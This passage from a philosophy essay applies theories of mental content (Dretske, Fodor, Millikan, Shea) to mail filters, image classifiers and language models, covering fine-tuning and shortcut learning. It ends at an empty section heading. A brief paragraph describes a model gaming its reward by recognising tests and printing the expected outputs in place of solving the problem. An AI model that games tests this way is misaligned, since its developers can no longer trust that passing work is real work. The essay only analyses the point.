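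### What a state learned to carry

Dretske's own solution to the disjunction problem was to look at how a state develops. A child learns what a bird is by seeing birds and other things while someone says which are birds. Eventually an internal state in the child responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later calls an aeroplane a bird, that is an error because the state developed to carry information about birds.

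But every sample of water in a child's lessons also contains oxygen atoms, so why isn't the child learning about oxygen? Dretske answered that we can test the child with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust. The child won't call rust "water", which shows that the child is responding to the features that carry information about water.

Fodor complains that learning has no clear end, but his more serious objection is about what would have happened during training. Suppose the horse detector never received a picture of a cow in the dark while it was being trained. If it had received one on the last day, the picture would have activated the same state that horses do. So we could just as well say that the network had learned to detect either horses or cows in the dark.

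Replying that a teacher would have corrected the mistake doesn't help if the correction counts because the teacher wanted the learner to pick out horses. The explanation then relies on the teacher's thoughts about horses, but Dretske was trying to explain how thoughts get their content in the first place.

A network's training makes this reply a little stronger, because we can describe a correction as a recorded answer and a change to the weights, without mentioning anyone's intentions. But the state would then refer to whatever the recorded answers tracked, including any consistent mistakes by the people who gave them. If those people always took ponies for donkeys, the horse detector would be correct not to respond to ponies. To avoid this, we would have to say that the state gets its meaning from their word "horse", and that goes beyond the state's causes.

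Dretske's child finishes learning once the state responds to the right information, but a network can finish training while still making errors on its training data. For example, Hotmail's volunteers often disagreed about near-identical messages, and a filter that gives such messages nearly the same score couldn't match all their answers. If information requires a probability of 1, then throughout training the filter's label didn't carry the information that recipients would call a message spam.

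### Do cows depend on horses?

In 1987, Fodor proposed a solution that doesn't rely on learning, and he later refined it. A cow in the dark activates the detector because it looks like a horse. If horses didn't activate the state, cows wouldn't either, but horses could go on activating it if cows stopped. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a state means "horse" if:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
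2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, and horses don't depend on it in the same way.
3. This dependence holds at a given time, and isn't just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at the sound of a bell only because it previously salivated at food, but salivating isn't a thought about food that could be false.

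The theory seems to give the right answer about the horse detector. If engineers gave the network a better night camera, cows would stop activating the state but horses would still activate it. If they removed the network's response to horse-like outlines, neither animal would activate it. The cow's effect therefore depends on the horse's but not the reverse, so the theory counts the cow's activation of the state as an error.

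The main objection is that this dependence needs an explanation. An internal state is a physical event with many possible causes, and it isn't obvious why cows should be able to produce it only because horses can. It would be circular to answer that the state means "horse" and the network mistakes cows for horses, because the dependence was supposed to explain what the state means.

For an image network, we can explain why both horses and cows in the dark activate the state without mentioning meaning, but the explanation doesn't support Fodor's theory. Both animals activate the state because their outlines produce certain pixels. If every horse changed shape tomorrow, horses would stop activating the state, but cows in the dark would still activate it. So the cows' effect on the state depends on the network's response to outlines, not on horses. It depends on horses historically, since the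 network acquired that response by training on images of them, but Fodor's third condition excludes history.

This brings back the problem of distance, because the response to certain pixels now looks more basic than the response to horses. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory doesn't imply that states refer to such stimulation. *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes both. In practice, many different patterns activate such a state, and removing the response to one leaves the responses to the others intact. There may therefore be no single response on which all the rest depend, in which case the state has no meaning on Fodor's theory.

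Lookalikes cause a further difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish and called "jade". If either mineral stopped causing a state, the other would too. The dependence is symmetric, so the state can't refer to either mineral. The same goes for the search engine's "reedfinch" vector and the two species of bird.

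Critics also point out that electrodes could produce a brain state directly, without any horse being involved. Engineers can do the equivalent to a network by writing a number into its memory. If such an intervention counts as a cause of the state, condition 2 fails for almost all of a network's labels.

### The mail filter again

The filter made 200 errors among the first 10,000 messages on each of the consent, complaint and server readings. If it missed 100 of the 4,000 spam messages and flagged 100 good ones, it flagged 4,000 messages, of which 3,900 were spam on all three readings.

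If the label refers to whatever causes it, its extension includes the 100 good messages that the filter flagged, so flagging them wasn't an error. Requiring a *reliable* cause doesn't favor any of the three readings over the others. On Dretske's definition, the flag doesn't carry the information that a message is spam on any of the readings, because the probability is only 97.5%. It does carry the information that the message's words and sender's address add up to a high score, which is the filter's equivalent of the pixels.

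We could relax the definition and look for the strongest statistical connection, but there are two ways to measure that connection. The table adds the 200 newsletters that recipients had asked for but would now report. The filter flagged 150 of them.

| Candidate referent | How many such messages the filter flags | How many flagged messages are of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited bulk mail | 3,900 of 4,000 (97.5%) | 3,900 of 4,150 (94.0%) |
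| Mail that recipients would report | 4,050 of 4,200 (96.4%) | 4,050 of 4,150 (97.6%) |
| Mail from the group of servers | 3,900 of 4,000 (97.5%) | 3,900 of 4,150 (94.0%) |

The last column gives the probability of the referent given the label, following Dretske, and it favours the complaint reading. The measure in the middle column resembles the one in Robert Rupert's 1999 theory, on which a term refers to the natural kind whose members are most effective at causing it. This measure favours the consent and server readings equally. Rupert's theory doesn't strictly apply, since spam isn't a natural kind. But without the restriction to natural kinds, messages containing "winner" twenty times would probably score higher than all three candidates.

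Neither consent nor complaints directly cause the score, because the filter has no record of consent and a complaint comes after the score. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, defends a theory on which a state can refer to something that varies with it but doesn't cause it, as long as the state's function is to vary with that thing. On this theory, complaints would again be a possible referent, but we would need to know the label's function.

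Dretske's appeal to learning gives a better result. The 150 flagged newsletters came through ordinary servers, so something other than the server must have raised their scores, and the oxygen test therefore counts against the server reading. Whether the label refers to unsolicited mail or to mail that recipients would report depends on the training. If recipients supplied the answers, and the training mail included newsletters they were tired of, the complaint reading fits best. If the two kinds of mail coincided throughout training, as they did in the 10,000 messages, the training favours neither reading.

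On Fodor's theory, the label probably has no referent, because it has no single cause on which its other causes depend. In a realistic filter, thousands of combinations of words will exceed the threshold, and most would still exceed it if we removed the weight on any one word.

### A warning to interpretability researchers

Johnswentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, brought the disjunction problem to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal states of networks represent. In this dialogue, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, they argue that most interpretability methods rely on correlations, as the early philosophical theories did. A researcher might search for a vector that is active if and only if a picture involves horses. But if the network sometimes mistakes a cow for a horse, its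 real horse vector will also be active for that cow, so it will fail this test.

The researcher might then conclude that the vector is polysemantic, meaning that it stands for several unrelated things. Johnswentworth and Petersen point out that it might instead stand for one thing and sometimes be wrong. Both explanations could fit the same activations, so more pictures of cows at night wouldn't necessarily show which is right. Johnswentworth and Petersen suggest also asking what training selected the vector to do, which would be something like its biological function.

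They are less sure about language models. If a model writes that the earth is flat, we call this an error because we read the sentence as a claim about the earth. But the model may be doing well at the task it was trained on, which is predicting the next words. The sentence would then be false only because of how people interpret it, as with a false sentence in an encyclopedia.

One reader replied that researchers create the problem by considering only real objects as candidates for what the vector refers to. If the vector means "looks like a horse", its response to the cow is correct. This avoids the disjunction, but the vector then refers to an appearance instead of an animal, which brings its referent back closer to the pixels.

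### Are mistakes just wrong predictions?

Another reader proposed a different test, by which taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch will reveal. Someone who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong, but someone who expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability may have had a state that means "horse or cow at night". On this view, checking all the predictions settles whether the classification was correct.

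This suggestion helps because it gives "horse" and "horse or cow at night" different consequences. But it needs some adjustment, because a network might correctly classify a black-and-white horse and wrongly predict brown fur, or mistake a cow for a horse and correctly predict that it will eat grass. We would have to consider the whole range of predictions that the state leads to, not just one.

The predictions also need content of their own. If a network predicts "brown fur", we can ask whether that state refers to fur or to brown pixels. We can avoid this question when a network predicts its own future inputs, such as the next frame of a video, because we can compare the predicted pixel values with the actual ones. But this comparison only detects errors in pixels, which can reveal the difference between a horse and a cow when the light improves, but not between two species of reedfinch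 that look the same in every picture.

A simple mail filter doesn't predict what will happen after it moves a message. By the reader's test, it therefore never makes a mistake, even when it puts a plumber's invoice in the junk folder. If systems that only sort can't misrepresent anything, then their labels don't refer to spam in the sense we have been discussing, because that sense requires a difference between the messages that get a label and the messages that should get it.

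We might treat the score itself as a prediction, since it corresponds to a probability, but we have to say what it is the probability of. If it is the probability that the message is spam, we have assumed the referent we were looking for. If it is the probability that the recipient would call the message spam, the prediction is about an answer that nobody will request after training, and we get this interpretation from how the engineers trained the filter. Also, one legitimate message doesn't show that a probability of 82% was wrong. We would need to check whether about 82% of all messages with that score were spam, so the prediction-based test still wouldn't tell us that junking this particular invoice was an error.

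Engineers could have the filter make predictions that it can check, such as whether the recipient will open, answer or report each message. Its errors in predicting reports would help it distinguish tiresome newsletters from welcome ones. They would not help it distinguish messages the recipient had consented to from those they had not, unless the lack of consent affected what the recipient did with a message.

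## Does a history of success settle what a state refers to?

Many of the theories so far need an account of what a label is supposed to do. Teleosemantics, the family of theories on which content depends on function, bases that account on history.

The standard example of a function is the heart's. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Doctors make use of the noise, but the heart's function is to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of what pumping did for earlier animals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Larry Wright gave the first developed defence of this idea in the 1970s. On his definition, the function of X is Z if and only if:

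1. Z is a consequence of X's being there.
2. X is there because it does Z.

The first clause seems to deny functions to parts that can't perform them, but a diseased pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. The second clause is too permissive. Suppose a man grips a pole and an electric current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, but that is hardly its function. Most later versions therefore require selection. On these versions, a part has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of its type did that led selection to preserve the type. Learning can also count as selection. But if functions are to explain original content, the selection process can't depend on anyone's purposes, because purposes already have content.

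Functions allow for error. If a state has the function of indicating horses and a cow sets it off at night, the state has failed, just as a gland can fail. This avoids the disjunction problem, in which the state's content seemed to have to include the cow.

Ramsey's principle ties content to the conditions under which an action would succeed, but it needs a separate account of what success is. Teleosemantics defines success as whatever earlier states of the same type achieved that explains why the type still exists. Those earlier successes help determine what the state refers to, whereas present successes are only evidence of it. A state can refer to something even if it is usually wrong about it. Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the first teleosemantic theories in the 1980s, gave the example of beavers, which dive when another beaver slaps the water with its tail. Most slaps may be false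 alarms, but they still mean danger, because diving helped earlier beavers only when there was danger.

### The frog and the pellet

The brain cells that make a frog snap at small, dark, moving spots are usually responding to flies. If an experimenter throws a small, dark pellet, the frog snaps at that too. Is the frog wrong about the pellet?

Millikan thinks a history of success does settle what a state refers to. She looks at the state's consumers, the mechanisms that use it. When a frog snaps at a spot, these include the mechanisms that move its tongue and digest the catch. Earlier snaps fed frogs only when the spot was food, so on her theory the state refers to frog food, even though the frog's eye can't distinguish food from pellets.

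Karen Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces the state. Its function is to respond to things because they are small, dark and moving. The pellet is all of these, so the frog represents it correctly even though it gets no food. The frog would misrepresent a large, pale leaf if brain damage made it snap at one. This reading fits neuroscientists' explanations of how frogs catch flies, since nothing in the eye responds to nutrition. But the cells that respond to small, dark, moving things also respond to a pattern on the frog's retina, so Neander needed a further rule on which the state refers to the object and not the pattern.

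In 1992, Paul Pietroski described a problem case for Millikan's theory. He imagined creatures called kimus. A mutation gives one kimu a mechanism that produces an internal state in response to red. It likes red, so it climbs a hill every morning towards the sunrise. This happens to keep it away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley below, and its descendants spread. The state helped earlier kimus only because there were no snorfs uphill, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the state refers to the absence of snorfs. Yet a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. Millikan can accept that the state has this content, but the content is then a poor guide to what a kimu will do when someone shows it a red cloth in a valley full of snorfs.

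David Papineau's theory starts with desires. A desire is for the result it has the function of bringing about, and a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. This is close to Whyte's success semantics, with a history of selection in place of reinforcement. Selection can exclude some imitation cherries that reinforcement couldn't. If a taste for cherries spread because cherries nourished people, an imitation that tastes right but contains no nourishment doesn't satisfy the desire, though an equally nourishing one would. But a frog may not have separate beliefs and desires, and Papineau later accepted that for such simple creatures there may be no fact about which candidate content is right.

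| Account | What the frog's state refers to | Snap at a pellet | Snap at a large leaf after brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error |
| Neander | A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Error |
| Papineau, for simple creatures | Nothing more definite than what the candidates share | No settled answer | Error |

### Did selection favour catching flies or catching dark spots?

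Jerry Fodor thought the dispute over the frog showed that teleosemantics had failed. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were flies, so a frog that snapped at such things was snapping at flies. The same number of frogs survive whether we describe their target as flies or as small, dark, moving things, so Fodor concluded that natural selection can't favour one description over the other.

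A toy that Elliott Sober described in 1984 provides part of the answer. Balls of several sizes fall through a stack of sieves, and only the smallest, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy therefore selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small, since their colour has no effect on whether they fall through. Two properties can always occur together even when only one of them causes the result.

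This rules out descriptions that don't help explain why such frogs survived. It doesn't settle the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, because both of their descriptions are part of that explanation. The prey's being dark and moving caused the frog to snap, and its being nutritious caused the benefit.

One response is that the remaining indeterminacy is harmless. A biologist who knows what the cells respond to, and what frogs gain from it, can predict everything the frog will do. It isn't clear what more there is to know. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised 2025), a paper on language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about determinate content as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations.

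That seems acceptable for the frog, which has no use for the distinction. It is harder to accept when the distinction matters to someone. Whether the mail filter was wrong to flag those 150 tiresome newsletters matters to their senders and recipients. If the filter's history leaves that question open, people will have to settle it some other way.

### Shea's task functions

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness to focus on simpler states, so his theory suits filters better than most theories do.

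The first stage identifies what the system does. A *task function* is an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. And there must be a suitable reason why the system produces it. Either its past consequences stabilised it, or someone designed the system to bring it about. Shea recognises three ways for consequences to stabilise an outcome:

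- Natural selection favours organisms whose ancestors produced it.
- Producing it helps an individual organism to persist, and so to go on producing it.
- The system learns from feedback to produce it.

Next we look inside for states that carry usable information. A state $R$ carries information about a condition $C$ if it changes the probability of $C$:

$$P(C \mid R) \neq P(C)$$

The difference must hold for a single underlying reason, so that the system can rely on it in new cases. This requirement is much weaker than the certainty Dretske demanded, and nearly every state will carry information about a great many conditions.

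The last stage narrows down the conditions that correlate with $R$. The content of $R$ is the condition whose correlation with $R$ directly explains how the system performs its task function. A correlation is not direct in this sense if it helps explain the performance only through another correlation. For example, a frog's state also correlates with warm weather, because that is when flies are about, but the warmth explains the frog's meals only through the flies.

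Structural correspondences can explain success just as correlations can. Williams describes the best-known case, the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations excite one another strongly. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these connections before the rat moves, to find a short path to its goal. If rats do plan this way, the match between the connections and the layout of the locations explains their success, and the cells represent places.

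### The filter's history

Suppose a provider trained its mail filter on recipients' answers, and that in the training mail the unsolicited bulk messages were exactly the ones recipients would report and exactly the ones sent from a certain group of servers. When we applied Dretske's appeal to learning to mail of this kind, it favoured neither the consent reading nor the complaint reading, but Shea's theory can decide between them.

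Feedback stabilised the outcome in which mail that recipients would call spam goes to the junk folder. The score correlates with all three properties, but only whether recipients would report the mail directly explains why training left the weights as they are. If recipients had liked the mail from those servers, the same correlation between score and server would have pushed the weights the other way. Consent likewise mattered only insofar as it affected recipients' answers. The label therefore refers to mail that recipients would report, so flagging the 150 newsletters was correct.

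One entry in the filter's vector records whether a message came through the server, and the filter uses that entry to compute the score. The entry can still represent the server while the score represents likely complaints.

Now suppose staff at another provider had labelled the same training mail by checking their records for whether each recipient had consented. They would have given the same answers, and training would have produced the same weights. But this filter's label would refer to unsolicited bulk mail, and the 150 flags would be errors. The two filters behave identically, so a history of success settles more about what a label refers to than any record of how a filter sorts mail could.

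It may also support conflicting answers. A provider that cares only about consent might buy the first filter and install it to enforce consent. The filter would then have one task function from learning and another from its new owner's purpose. Both are legitimate on Shea's definition if installing a system for a purpose counts as designing it. The filter's classifications of the newsletters would be correct by one function and wrong by the other, so this indeterminacy isn't harmless.

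### Swampman and the copied file

Critics usually illustrate a strange consequence of teleosemantics with an example Donald Davidson gave in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate goes to his house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy. But it has no history of evolution or learning, so none of its states has a function. On a theory that bases content on such functions, it has no thoughts about the house or the friends.

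Davidson himself accepted that Swampman would mean nothing by his words, but many others find this unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues who wanted a scientific account of content, which found that Swampman was the most important thing keeping them from accepting teleosemantics.

Its defenders reply that they are describing what content turns out to be in the actual world, just as chemists found out what water is. Ordinary speakers can recognise water without being experts on its nature, and a strong impression that XYZ is water doesn't make it water. This reply shows that the intuition could be mistaken, but gives little reason to think it is.

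Shea's reply concedes more, since Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from what happens, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* likewise tries to reconcile the intuition with a historical condition, on which content requires structures "for whose continued presence there is a function-bestowing causal reason". A structure that arose by luck could presumably meet this condition as soon as it began to help its owner survive. Others drop the historical condition and define a part's function by what it is now disposed to contribute. On that definition Swampman thinks from the first second, but we have to say which contributions count, and in which surroundings.

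Networks are often duplicated, since copying one takes a single command. On a historical theory, the copy refers to things because it inherits the original's history. It has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of its training, just as a frog inherits genes that earlier frogs' successes preserved. This distinguishes the copy from Swampman, the imagined duplicate of a person that forms in a swamp and has no such history.

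For a true counterpart, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained language model. They hold that its states refer to nothing until someone trains it, though even brief training would begin to give them functions. In a second case, a model goes through only the first phase of its training but ends up, by luck, with the weights that the full training would have produced. On their view, it has only the content that the first phase can give.

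If an engineer works out the weights by hand, the engineer's purpose gives them a function, but their content then seems to be derived, as with the coin tester.

| How the network got its weights | Content if a history of selection is necessary | Content if present organisation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Yes |
| Copying a trained network's file | Yes, inherited from the original | Yes |
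| Random numbers that happen to match | None at first | Yes |
| An engineer's calculation | Only what the engineer's purposes supply | Yes |

On the historical view, the labels in two identical files on one computer could refer to different things, and no test of either file would reveal the difference. An investigator would have to read the training records. This is no odder than a perfect forgery of a banknote not being money, but it limits what researchers can learn by inspecting weights.

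Persistence may matter here too. Suppose the southern owners of the "reedfinch" search engine keep it running because it finds their birds. If Shea's second kind of stabilisation extends from organisms to software, the engine's persistence could give the label a new function without any retraining. But a critic could call that function derived, because the owners keep the engine for their own reasons.

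### The Vector Grounding Problem

Mail filters have at least received messages that people wanted or didn't want, but a language model trained only on text has never encountered a dog. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the computer's position to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each string of symbols leads only to more strings. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about vectors and call it the Vector Grounding Problem.

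The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) distinguishes five meanings of "grounding", such as connecting words to the senses or establishing common ground in conversation. The relevant one here is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it stands for in the world. For this, the paper takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

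Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the first condition easy to meet. People who deal with the world write the text, so the text carries information about the world, and a model that learns from the text carries that information indirectly. Whether this lets the model refer to what the writers referred to is a separate question. The second condition is harder to meet, and Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two arguments that language models meet it.

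The first concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In the authors' simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. The authors argue that internal states survive this process because they carry information about the world that helps the model answer truthfully, and that the states therefore acquire the function of tracking the facts. A state with that function can misrepresent, so a chatbot that sometimes invents things may still refer to the things it is wrong about.

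Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning made the difference between meaning and no meaning, when models are impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is a separate matter from having meaning, since many simple organisms have meaningful states. An example from biology supports them. Penguins' flippers evolved from wings used for flight, but on "modern history" theories of function, recent selection determines what they are for now. Fine-tuning could likewise give a new function to a state that first developed for predicting text.

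But fine-tuning may have preserved the state for some reason other than its tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that the method in their example also penalises the model for departing far from its earlier behaviour, and some states may survive for that reason alone. To show that a state has the new function, we would need evidence that training would have weakened it if it had been uninformative.

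They also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than situations, so it can be more efficient for a model to track the situation than to memorise descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed states that encode which squares are the current player's, the opponent's or empty. When researchers altered those states, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

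This is good evidence that the states play a role in prediction. It is weaker evidence that they refer to anything beyond the text, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board. Tracking the board is therefore tracking a property of the list, and no physical board need exist. A list of sentences about dogs doesn't determine the facts about dogs in that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit this argument to restricted domains.

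They think adding a camera wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that takes in pictures may have learned only about patterns of pixels. In a later summary of the paper, they are more interested in recent robot models that train on images and actions together, where some states are retained because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended. They also raise the possibility that networks have contents of their own that match no human concept. A filter's label could then refer to something that neither "spam" nor any other English word describes.

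### Selection without generations

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A model's internal states must carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share a structure with what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite training to meet the last condition. In their 2024 preprint, they note an important difference from evolution, which is that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards lower loss. They don't think this prevents training from counting as selection, and it is hard to see why it should, since training finds improvements more directly but still keeps them because they are improvements.

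But meeting the condition doesn't settle what the states refer to. The preprint gives the example of toads whose states spread because they helped toads hunt flies, and concludes, as Neander does, that the states represent small, dark, moving objects. Millikan could conclude from the same history that they represent food.

A different worry is whether training selects individual states or only whole networks. For the mail filter we can see exactly what happens. After each message, gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weight $w_i$ by

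$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p - y)\,x_i$$

where $p$ is the filter's estimated probability of spam, $y$ is 1 if the recipient called the message spam and 0 otherwise, $x_i$ is the message's count of word $i$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take the earlier message with one "winner" and one "unsubscribe", which the filter gave a probability of 82%, and suppose that the recipient called it good. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights on both words fall by about 0.08, and so does the constant. The weight on "meeting" doesn't move, because that word wasn't in the message. The same message would now get about 78%.

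Gradient descent adjusts each part according to its own contribution to the error, which natural selection can't do with a single animal. But it lowered both weights equally, although perhaps only "winner" caused the error. Training can separate the two words' effects only with messages that contain one word without the other. A weight that no message affects stays where it is, so its survival isn't evidence that it is useful. Many engineers therefore use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight then stays large only if the data keep restoring it, much as a trait is maintained when selection keeps weeding out harmful mutations.

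Weights aren't internal labels, though. The score exists only while the filter is processing a message, and in a large network a single state depends on many weights. Perhaps training preserves a type of state by preserving the weights that produce it, as evolution preserves a type of brain cell by preserving genes. But in a large network, it may be hard to show that training preserves any particular state in this way, and not just the network as a whole. Engineers also select whole networks when they train several and keep only the best.

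Coelho Mollo and Millière need the stronger claim, since they require that selection gave the state itself a function. Shea's theory requires only that the system have a task function, and the system's states get their contents from their role in explaining how it performs that function.

### Truth or low loss?

Training lowers the loss, and nothing guarantees that a low loss requires the truth. In the method from Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, Direct Preference Optimization, the loss for one comparison is

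$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_0(b)}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the answer the judge chose and $b$ is the one the judge rejected. The probabilities the model now assigns to them are given by $\pi$, and those it assigned before fine-tuning by $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, as in the filter, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. The judge only determines which answer is $a$.

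Suppose judges make 1,000 comparisons and choose the true answer in 950. In the other 50, they share a misconception and choose the false one. A state that tracked the judges' beliefs would help lower the loss in all 1,000 comparisons, while one that tracked the facts would help lower it in 950 and raise it in 50. The model might still end up tracking the facts if they were easier to learn than people's misconceptions, but the training favours tracking belief, as it did with the raters who hadn't heard that Poland had moved its capital.

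*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws roughly this conclusion from teleosemantics itself. It argues that text prediction gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards human beliefs, which may not be true. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

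Shea's requirement of a direct explanation seems to favour the critics. The server reading of the filter's label failed because the server affected training only through what recipients thought of its mail. Likewise, facts about dogs affect fine-tuning only through what judges think about dogs. A defender could reply that the developers designed the chatbot to give true answers and hired judges as a means to that end, and Shea allows design to supply a task function. But then the meaning would depend on the developers' intentions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted meaning that doesn't depend on human interpretation.

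Millikan's view gives them a better reply. She would ask what the users of a state need, and if those users include people who act on the chatbot's answers, they need the answers to be true. Someone who follows false advice about a dog's medicine gains nothing if a judge would have believed it too. If developers keep a model because its advice works, and retrain it when the advice fails, then the usefulness of the advice helps explain why the model still has the states it does. Neander's approach would instead point to whatever the training responds to, which is the judges' choices, so she and Millikan would disagree about the chatbot for the same reason they disagreed about the frog.

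Some training does not need a judge, such as when a developer rewards a model for writing a program that passes a set of tests. Whether the program passes does not depend on what anyone believes, but success still means only passing the tests. A program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

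## Do systems that succeed track what their labels name?

Machine learning researchers call recognising the tests a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a cue that solves the task on the available data but isn't what the designers had in mind. The standard comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse who became famous around 1900 because he could supposedly count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject, reports that careful examination showed Hans was responding to subtle expressions on his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

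Tests for shortcuts in networks work in much the same way. Researchers find a cue that usually accompanies the thing the label names, separate the two, and see which one the label follows. If the label follows the cue, it may refer to the cue, or it may still refer to the named thing, which the network detects badly.

### The photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in which people recorded which of 20 kinds of object were present. The first, a Fisher vector classifier, summarises small local patterns in different parts of a picture and then computes a weighted sum, much like the mail filter. The second was a deep network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They did about equally well on horses.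 Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45% for the first and 81.60% for the second.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then divided each score $f(x)$ among the pixels of the picture, so that

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

where $R_p$ is the contribution of pixel $p$. In the deep network, the largest contributions came from the horse and its rider. In the Fisher vector classifier, they often came from the lower left corner, where there was a photographer's tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. The pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the horse photographs there very often had a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing.

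To check that the tag mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled the picture "horse", while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

The label can't refer to tagged pictures alone, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag and the classifier still ranked most of them well. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps of pixel contributions and found that the classifier also responded to a horse with a rider, and to hurdles and other riding scenery. The rival referent is therefore something like "tagged picture or riding scene", which raises the disjunction problem again.

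The choice between "horse" and this disjunction would depend on what determined the recorded answers. If the training pictures had included a tagged car, the annotators would presumably have recorded that it showed no horse, and training would have reduced the tag's influence. The tag gained its influence only because it accompanied horses, just as warm weather is relevant to a frog only because flies accompany it. On Shea's theory, the label then refers to horses, or at least to what the annotators would call horses, and applying it to the sports car is an error.

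A photo agency could have trained the same classifier to find its own pictures, using a collection in which its pictures were exactly the ones with horses. The weights would be the same, but if someone added the agency's tag to a picture of a car, the classifier's response would no longer be an obvious mistake. Editing pictures shows what the label responds to, but it can't distinguish this history from the real one. It settles what the label refers to only for someone who thinks that a label refers to whatever now causes it.

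The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded oblong ones by repeating the border pixels. Around an aeroplane this padding is usually plain blue, and the network was using it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing how the padding was made strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they looked through the maps by hand, and found it only by grouping the maps automatically.

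### Shortcuts without recorded answers

CLIP learned from pictures and the text around them, without annotators labeling which pictures showed trucks. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in networks trained without such labels. They trained simple classifiers on CLIP's vectors to distinguish eight types of truck, with 85.0% accuracy. But CLIP's vectors for two garbage trucks were similar partly because both pictures had a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers put a logo on every picture, so that it no longer helped distinguish the types, accuracy fell to 80.5%, which suggests that the logo explains a small part of the success.

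Kauffmann and colleagues got more worrying results with X-rays. They combined 2,597 older X-rays, none showing COVID-19, with 535 from a newer collection that included COVID-19 cases. A classifier that used the vectors of PubMedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the disease). It classified all the older X-rays correctly but, in the newer collection, wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who didn't have COVID-19. PubMedCLIP was treating X-rays as similar because they had similar text printed on them.

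CLIP's training rewarded matching pictures with their text, and words inside a picture are often a good guide to the text that accompanies it. A part of the vector that responds to printed text may therefore be doing exactly what training preserved it for, so it would be odd to say that CLIP's vectors detect trucks badly here. But Kauffmann and colleagues trained the classifier they added on answers about trucks, so its "truck" label can be wrong about a picture even if the vector it uses contains no error. To know whether a shortcut is a mistake, we need to know which stage of training the label came from.

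### Fifty networks with the same score

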